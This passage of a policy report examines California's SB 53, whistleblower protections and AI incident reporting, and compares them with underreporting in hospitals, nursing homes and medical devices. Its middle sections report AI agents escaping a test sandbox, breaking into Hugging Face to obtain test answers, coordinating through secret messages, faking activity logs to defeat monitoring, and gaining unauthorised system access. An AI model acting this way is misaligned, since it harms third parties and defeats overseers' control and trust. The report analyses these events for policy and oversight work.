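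The exemption covers only statements. A developer that fails to follow its programme commits a separate violation, even if it sincerely believes it complied.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

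OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to evaluate. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI had promised "clearer operational guidance" when it issued the current version of the framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

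Under OpenAI's defence, if safeguards apply only to models with a certain ability and the company cannot reliably test for that ability, it may never have to apply them.

SB 53 was in force by then. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to be a large frontier developer. Whether the release also broke the act depends first on whether the Preparedness Framework was the safety programme the act required of OpenAI in February, since the company did not publish its separate governance framework until May. If it was, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for failure to follow it, and a court would have to decide what the disputed words meant. A charge that OpenAI made a misleading statement would be weaker, because the company disclosed the possible shortfall in the same report. Gallagher points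 out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

A watchdog tends to pick cases that look bad, so these examples can't show how often developers keep their promises. There is little systematic evidence. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts. The report counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

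In October 2024, after reviewing the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic openly reported four shortfalls. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and not designed one group of tests to provide the required safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. Some of its remedies made the rules easier to follow, such as lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replacing the fixed safety margin with informal estimates.

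### Who could notice a breach?

Outsiders learned about the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI disclosed it. When a company is less open, its own staff are the most likely to notice a breach, and SB 53 gives them two levels of protection. The Institute for Law & AI explains that every employee is protected against retaliation for reporting a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a company's failure to follow its legal programme, a misleading statement or an unreported incident. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

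The San Francisco Public Press describes the protection as limited to employees in critical safety roles. The institute's broader reading is more convincing, because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the authorities.

Contractors have neither form of protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The governor's expert group had recommended protecting them, and the San Francisco Public Press notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. The institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Outside organisations that evaluate models are also unprotected. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower protection, arguing that if too many people qualified,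 more of them would use it unfairly against companies, which also have trade secrets to protect.

The choice of legal programme also affects whistleblowers. An Anthropic engineer who reports a breach of the legal programme is reporting a violation of law, but one who reports a breach of the RSP usually isn't, unless the company has also made a false statement about it. Without a violation of law, the engineer is protected only if they are a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the breach created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. As the institute points out, a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. Anthropic's promise in the RSP to protect staff who report breaches of it is also voluntary.

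Vague clauses make reporting riskier even for protected staff. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, and if the wording is ambiguous, the company can argue that the belief was unreasonable. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation. The employee's own lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. The employee can seek damages and a court order, and the company may have to prove that it did not retaliate. SB 53 does rely on private lawsuits here, but they compensate the employee, not the victims of an accident.

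A successful report may still achieve little. The institute finds that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has not broken the law.

### What a published promise is still worth

Before SB 53, the state had no penalty designed for developers that ignored their own safety policies. Now the Attorney General can seek one if a large developer fails to follow the safety programme the law requires. Anthropic argued that the law would ensure that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". They can still do so openly if they publish the change and give a reason, which lets customers, journalists and legislators see what they have dropped.

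Self-written rules can also lead to real precautions. Anthropic says that the RSP led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025, before any of the three state laws existed. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. Although this is the company's own account, it is evidence that a developer will sometimes bind itself to more than the law requires. By the same account, Anthropic could implement these safeguards on its own, and it rewrote the policy before reaching risk levels at which the promised safeguards might have been impossible without help from others.

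Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball considers the lack of prescribed standards arguably a strength, because AI changes so fast. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical standards, but argues that the companies subject to them should not either. An outside auditor alone would not solve this problem, because a company that makes weak promises can easily pass an audit against them.

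A published promise could also matter in a negligence case. If the developer in the Sacramento example had promised to test every agent's permissions and then skipped the test, it would struggle to argue that the test was unreasonable or too expensive. A court would not have to treat the promise as the legal standard, because a company can promise more or less than reasonable care requires. But the court could consider a voluntary policy as well as the legal programme, so leaving a promise out of the programme would not limit the families in the same way as it limits the Attorney General.

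Developers have a reason to promise less, because each specific commitment in a legally required safety programme exposes them to a penalty if they break it and could help a plaintiff after an accident. A vague commitment reduces both risks, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard that would rule it out.

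## Did the reporting laws catch the AI incidents of 2026?

Under SB 53, developers write their own safety programmes, but the legislature defined the "critical safety incidents" they must report. The act had been in force for six months when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers. California's Office of Emergency Services later said the law had not required a report.

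In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking skills. It switched off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in its released products and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

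### Four kinds of incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, though only California's act was in force in July. The definition has four categories:

1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or injury results.
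2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which rules out the first three. That leaves the fourth, which has three conditions.

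Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may have just used every available means of solving the task, and in July no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence points towards deception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in late August. Mission Local says the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is hard to explain except as an attempt to defeat monitoring.

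The law's exception for evaluations applies only to those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Mission Local omits this limit when it summarises the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would excuse anything that happens during a test. OpenAI had designed this evaluation to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exception.

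They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. The breach came nowhere near the casualties or damage that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe. Better hacking skills raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in a model. One could reply that an incident can "demonstrate" a risk without bringing a disaster close, and that hundreds of agents carrying out an attack nobody ordered is some evidence that the same controls would fail in a worse case. A court might accept that argument, but a developer could reasonably reject it.

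An incident must also meet all three conditions. A company lawyer who thought each was 60 per cent likely to be met, and treated them as independent, would estimate about a 22 per cent chance that the company had to report the incident.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the definition is circular. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has grown, without an investigation, but the report is supposed to give the government what it needs to start one. If the act's 15-day deadline ran from 21 July, when OpenAI announced its agents' role, it would have expired on 5 August, weeks before METR published its findings. OpenAI had the logs and could have reached a view sooner, but the state had no such evidence to help it question the company's decision.

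At a state hearing on privacy and consumer protection on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His statement was firmer than Arnold and Llerena's view and came before METR's report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She added that when the legislature passed the law, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for a report.

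If the office has received no reports, developers may have had nothing to report or may have failed to report incidents. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the office's first yearly summary of the confidential reports isn't due until 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, the office would look hardest at companies that never file. To do that, it would need investigative powers like those Arnold and Llerena want states to give their agencies.

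### How the definition became so narrow

On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced the amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law (press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to the San Francisco Public Press, the July draft would have required companies to report the theft or unauthorised modification of a model's core code if it could lead to safety risks, but a small change on 5 September limited this duty in the final text to cases in which somebody was injured or killed.

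Thomas Woodside, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, explained that theft matters before anyone is hurt because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. By the time an injury triggers the duty to report, the stolen model may have been in use for months.

Nobody has taken credit for the September edits. Wiener's communications director said they followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but his staff could not say who had asked for which change. Some of the edits weakened the bill, but one strengthened it by halving the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe, from 100 to 50.

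Even without the September edit, the clause that the San Francisco Public Press describes would probably not have covered the July 2026 incident. It concerned theft of a developer's model or tampering with it, whereas in that incident OpenAI's models attacked somebody else. With the edit, however, the legislature gave up the principle that a company should report a serious security failure before anyone is hurt.

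New York also gave up a broader reporting rule. Its 2025 bill covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including cases in which a model escaped, acted without a user's request or slipped out of human control. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to civilisation, praised the bill for closing California's loophole. The amended act, which takes effect in 2027, uses California's definition and so has the same loophole.

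The public could easily have expected more from the reporting laws. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Los Angeles Times said companies would have to report critical incidents such as cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems. The breach of Hugging Face was a cyberattack that involved unsafe behaviour by an autonomous system.

### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. That was quick compared with the year's other cases.

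Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that Anthropic also admitted that its Claude models had broken out of testing environments and into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and traces the faulty tests back to April. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI on 4 September to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, it also alleged that the company's models had obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

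| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When authorities and the public learned | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July by its own account; California says it missed earlier signs | Attack public on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | No, according to the Office of Emergency Services |
| OpenAI models take data from Australian government websites | June 2026 | Apparently after the July attack | By 16 November, when California sued | Not under SB 53, unless it met the fourth category |
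| Claude models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | Not under SB 53, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May 2026 | Unclear; OpenAI noticed irregular activity that month | 4 September, from Reuters | Not under SB 53, according to Mission Local; arguable under EU law |

The public waited three to four months to hear about the German website, and about as long for the earliest of Anthropic's cases. It heard about the attack on Hugging Face within days because Hugging Face noticed and disclosed it. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a longer list of breakouts at OpenAI and other companies. The companies often disclosed these weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

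This makes the Hugging Face breach a poor test of how useful a reporting duty is. By 21 July, about as much information was available online as SB 53's short report would have contained. The report would not have included the details Arnold and Llerena wanted: how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

A prompt report about the German website could have been far more useful. The state would have learned in May or June that agents were getting out and interfering with other people's systems, in time to ask about OpenAI's testing before July.

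But a company can report only what it has noticed. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. If so, even a broad reporting duty with a short deadline would not have produced a report before the victim's own announcement. The state, however, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. Without a duty to monitor, a duty to report gives a company no reason to look for problems and may even discourage it from looking. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company gains by assessing risks less if a report is due only when an assessment finds something and the law sets no minimum for the assessment.

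### The agency's defence and OpenAI's proposal

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the act fairly, and the aim is sensible. AI companies suffer phishing and password theft like other companies, and a small state office that had to read about every incident could miss an important one. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the decisions California still has to make.

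The defence doesn't explain why the definition leaves out a developer's loss of control over hundreds of agents, which is rare and close to the law's purpose. Arnold and Llerena add that a report this short takes a company little work, so a legislature can ask for more of them and save the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. They would have developers report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. The July breach meets all three criteria. Developers would still judge what counts as unexpected, so Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to refine the definition by rule.

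Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and his executive order of 18 September began that process. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), one of the order's aims is an updated definition that would include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", which suggests that the governor thought the existing wording was inadequate.

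OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence for the other side. No American law made it announce that its agents were responsible, yet it did so within five days of Hugging Face's disclosure. It later let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, within limits it set. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and, according to Reuters, promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". But OpenAI's role might have come out anyway, since Hugging Face had begun its own investigation. The German case, which OpenAI did not announce first, suggests that voluntary disclosure works better when the victim has already spoken publicly.

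On 21 August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, the state's AI law. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections during development to stop models from getting around a company's internal security.

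OpenAI's definition drops the requirement of death or injury, and the word "could" extends it to near misses, so it would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the Australian data. It might not cover the hijacking of a website that held nothing confidential. It would not cover another event in California's complaint, in which OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems, because no third party was involved. In the passage of its post that Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for monitoring but does not mention reporting. Monitoring would make developers look for incidents, which a reporting duty alone does not, but the state would learn nothing from it unless the amendment also required developers to report what they found.

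### The European duty

The European Union's AI Act requires the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Like most of SB 53's definition, the European one waits for harm, but it accepts more kinds of harm. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
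- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An intrusion that exposed personal data could therefore qualify even if it injured nobody, as long as it broke a duty protecting fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, goes further by listing serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. Developers who follow the code are expected to file a first report on such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

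It is less certain that these duties would have caught the incidents of 2026. The act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and one of the two models behind the July attack was unreleased and being tested internally. OpenAI could have relied on that exemption for at least part of what happened. The act would have covered the hijacking of the German website only if it did serious harm to property or breached a protected right. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, after all four incidents.

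If European regulators do receive such reports, officials in the United States could learn from them about an incident at an American company. Arnold and Llerena note that the act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

### From subpoena to lawsuit

California eventually got more information by demanding it. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach by early September. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to produce information. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company.

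California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no incident report had made public. International Business Times UK cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been trivial. But loss of control is one of SB 53's four categories, and without the words "death or injury" in the law, OpenAI might have had dozens of events to report.

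The subpoena did not work smoothly either. The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by supplying public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

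The complaint's title page cites California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but not SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the safety programme that SB 53 requires, he might have had a claim under the act even if OpenAI had no duty to report. He may have chosen the older laws because they offer him more. SB 53 provides for a fine, whereas under the older laws he is asking a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

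The definition of a critical safety incident had not changed by then. On 18 November, two days after the suit, Newsom released the recommendations of his four-person expert panel. They would expand the reporting of safety incidents and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State Senator Josh Becker had announced a Frontier AI Safety Act in October. However, KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes a bill about spending on safety research and independent verification, and does not mention the definition of an incident.

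Legislators could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. The reporting deadline matters less than the definition of a reportable incident, since a 48-hour limit would have changed nothing in July if OpenAI had no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena think that only the most serious incidents need an urgent response, and that a company dealing with something like the Hugging Face breach could send a brief notice first and a full account once it had the agents under control.

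## How well have reporting and compliance programmes worked in healthcare?

California's Office of Emergency Services cannot easily tell whether an AI developer that reports no incidents had none or withheld them, because it has no separate list of incidents to check against. In American healthcare, researchers can count the harms that reports missed by checking medical records and the bills hospitals send to Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. These documents exist whether or not anyone reports that a patient was harmed.

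### Harm in hospitals

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must track medical errors and harm to patients, analyse the causes and take steps to prevent a repeat. They usually do this with an incident reporting system, in which staff record what went wrong. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services tested these systems in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

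The inspectors randomly sampled 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the records for signs of harm, and doctors then examined the 420 flagged cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained these events, and received answers about 293 of them.

All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the 293 events, or about 14 per cent. They were no more likely to report the most serious events, reporting 2 of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported deaths included one from septic shock and four from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

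The inspectors counted known side effects as harm even when everyone had done their job well, so the 86 per cent that went unreported is a share of all harm, not only of harm caused by mistakes. Federal rules also did not define which events a hospital had to track, or require it to use incident reports to track them, so many of the omissions broke no rule.

In 2025 HHS OIG published a second review, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, of patients discharged ten years after the first group. The 2025 figures below come mostly from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

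| | 2012 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| When the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as a record | An entry in an incident reporting system | An entry in an incident reporting system or another surveillance system |
| Events recorded | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Events not recorded | 253 (86%) | 49%, with another 16% unclear |
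| Events the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

Hospitals seem to have improved, but the second review counted more kinds of system, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Those extra systems included reviews of medical records, which flagged 54 per cent of the events that hospitals captured in the later sample, and real-time monitoring of patients, which flagged 40 per cent. Hospitals were still no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm.

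In the first review, hospital administrators told the inspectors they thought 62 per cent of all the events went unreported because staff did not regard them as reportable. Often there had been no obvious error, the harm was an expected side effect, or it happened so frequently that staff had grown used to it. Staff reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, a common source of infection. None of the hospitals where the inspectors interviewed administrators kept a list of events that staff had to report.

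Another 25 per cent of the events were of kinds that staff usually reported. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. HHS OIG calculated that reporting all of these events would have raised the reporting rate only to 38 per cent. Most of the underreporting came from how staff understood harm.

The later review found the same confusion. Staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm. According to TechTarget, they could not distinguish another 20 per cent from the patient's underlying disease.

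Staff make these reports to their own hospital, and a regulator hears only about the events that the hospital passes on. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined how many of the 94 recorded events hospitals reported to outside authorities. Federal or state rules required them to report 15, and they reported 5 of those. They also voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 so that others could learn from them.

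*Few adverse events reported to state systems* describes an earlier review by the inspector general, which found that about 12 per cent of harm events met a state's reporting requirements but hospitals reported only 1 per cent, mostly because their own systems had never identified the rest. That does not explain the ten unreported events in the 2025 review, because the hospitals had all ten in their systems. Fifteen events is a small sample, but it is evidence that a company may know about a reportable event and still not report it.

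Few people check whether hospitals collect reports properly. Private accreditors certify most hospitals for Medicare, and in 2012 they told HHS OIG that they looked at how a hospital used its information about harm, but checked how it gathered that information only if they saw signs of a problem. In 2025 HHS OIG asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, to make sure that hospital inspectors give priority to the rule on tracking harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG lists the recommendation as closed without action in November 2025.

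### Falls in nursing homes

A hospital's internal reports mostly stay inside the hospital, but nursing homes report serious falls to CMS, which publishes the results. A nursing home that reports honestly can therefore look worse than its competitors.

Whenever a resident goes into hospital, the nursing home must complete an assessment that records how many falls with major injury the resident has had since the previous assessment. Major injuries include broken bones and bleeding around the brain. CMS uses these assessments to calculate a fall rate for each home, which it publishes on Care Compare, a website for people choosing a home. The rate for long-stay residents also counts towards the home's one-to-five-star rating.

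Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, checked nursing homes' assessments against hospitals' Medicare bills. A hospital has to give a diagnosis to be paid, and it has no reason to protect the nursing home's rating. The researchers counted a fall only if the resident went directly from the home to hospital and returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the home almost certainly learned of the injury.

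A study used hospital bills to identify 150,828 falls among nursing home residents between January 2011 and September 2015. Nursing homes had reported 57.5 per cent of them. The fall rates on the government website correlated only weakly with the rates calculated from hospital bills, at 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The published rates therefore gave families little help in finding a home where fewer people fell.

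Nursing homes use the same form to report falls in the month before a resident moved in. They reported 94.3 per cent of these falls, even though they have to learn of them from relatives and medical records. This is the strongest sign in any of these studies that a company reports less when it may be to blame.

Sanghavi and colleagues allow for a more innocent explanation, that homes do the paperwork better when a resident arrives than when one leaves. Homes may also have recorded some falls without recording how serious they were. On the question of whether the resident had fallen at all, homes reported between 63 and 83 per cent of the same kind of falls, depending on the residents' race and length of stay. A nurse who sends a resident to hospital may not yet know that a hip is broken, but CMS expects the home to correct the assessment once it learns of the injury.

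HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) repeated the exercise for July 2022 to June 2023. It found that nursing homes had failed to report 18,369 of the 42,236 falls that put a Medicare patient in hospital with a major injury. The methods differ slightly, but the unreported share was almost the same as the 42.5 per cent from a decade earlier. In 2023, OIG had also found that more than half of serious falls among people receiving care at home went unreported.

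Homes with published fall rates of 2 per cent of residents or less left out almost two-thirds of the falls that the inspectors found, compared with about one-third for homes with rates of 5 per cent or more. A home that leaves out falls looks safer than it is. One five-star home in New York had 13 falls but reported 3, and its published rate was 1.3 per cent, against a national average of 3.4 per cent.

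Leaving out falls lowers a home's published fall rate whatever the reason, so this pattern does not prove dishonesty. HHS OIG did not investigate why homes failed to report falls. For-profit homes left out 45 per cent of falls, compared with 39 per cent at non-profit homes and 33 per cent at government-owned ones. Profit may therefore explain some of the underreporting, but non-profit and government-owned homes also left out many falls.

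The state a home was in made a larger difference. Homes in South Dakota failed to report 21 per cent of falls and those in California 61 per cent, although they all complete the same federal form. The inspectors suggest that some states may train or inspect their homes better.

CMS now plans to calculate the fall rate from hospital bills as well as nursing homes' own reports, so homes could no longer reliably hide a fall by leaving it out. The change may take years, and HHS OIG still lists both of its recommendations as open. CMS already had the hospital bills it needed to find these omissions. Meanwhile, it plans to link some of its payments to nursing homes to the fall rate, which would give them another reason to leave falls out.

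### Late device reports and missing trial results

Medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), generally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They supply more than 95 per cent of the reports in the FDA's public database, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

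*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date the manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. Manufacturers filed 71 per cent on time, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025). The rest were late or lacked usable dates, and the late ones included 1,004 reports of deaths.

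The study takes its dates from the manufacturers and has no independent record comparable to the hospital bills, so it misses any event that nobody reported. If manufacturers left some reportable events unreported, fewer than 71 per cent of all reportable events reached the FDA on time.

Three manufacturers accounted for about half of the late reports, so the problem was far from universal. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) says that a manufacturer may knowingly hold a report back or may need time to verify what happened. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers think that on-time reporting is feasible and that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to believe the FDA will tolerate delay. MedTech Dive also cites Philips, which withdrew more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists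 at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports of problems before it notified the FDA.

Clinical trials are a clearer test of enforcement, because anyone can see which results are missing. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the registry's records for 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8 per cent of these trials, including 40.9 per cent that met the deadline.

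The FDA can seek a fine of more than $10,000 for each day that clinical trial results are overdue, but it had not fined anybody when the study appeared. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of detection was close to 100 per cent, but the expected fine was almost zero because the agency did not impose fines.

Drug and device companies had about three times the odds of meeting the deadline as universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside industry and the federal government. In nursing homes, by contrast, for-profit owners reported least. A large company has staff to file such documents, whereas a university researcher may have moved on to another project. Under-reporting can therefore result from poor administration as well as from a wish to hide bad news.

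### What the public database left out

Even a report filed on time may not reach the people who need it. From the late 1990s, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some device manufacturers send the agency periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of a separate report on each one. The summaries did not go into the public database. The manufacturers were not breaking the reporting rules, because they had the FDA's permission.

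Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019) that manufacturers had sent reports of at least 1.1 million incidents to a hidden FDA database since 2016. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received almost 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public figures would have seriously underestimated how often the staplers malfunctioned. The FDA ended the hidden reporting programme in 2019 and published the old reports, which covered more than 5 million incidents.

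Summaries had a sensible purpose, since they spared officials from reading thousands of near-identical reports about known problems. California's Office of Emergency Services has made a similar argument for not collecting every AI company's security incidents. But only the regulator saw the stapler numbers. SB 53 also keeps incident reports confidential, so an AI developer's customers could be as uninformed as the surgeon was, even if the developer reports everything the law requires.

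*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that 215 of the 5.1 million device reports in the public database between 2015 and 2019 were about products classed as medical software. That count excludes faults in software built into other machines. It may be low because few such products were on sale or because they were safe, but it may also be low because people do not recognise a software fault when it harms someone.

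*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. It concluded that the existing system was inadequate for judging whether such devices were safe and effective. The report form suits a machine that breaks and injures a patient on a particular day, but an AI system can do harm without breaking.

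Suppose a hospital uses a model to look for tumours in scans. The hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from the model's training images, and the model starts to miss 8 tumours in 100 instead of 5. Each missed tumour looks like a difficult case that a human might also have missed. Nobody has a malfunction to report, because the software is running as designed. The decline becomes visible only if somebody compares results for many patients before and after the change, and a form about a single event does not require that comparison.

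### Purdue Pharma's compliance programme

Gaps in the data rarely show what a company intended. Purdue Pharma's intent is clear because the company, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty.

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, admitted that it had misled doctors and others about how addictive OxyContin was. The company and three executives agreed to pay more than $600 million. Purdue Pharma also accepted five years of monitoring by the health department's inspector general.

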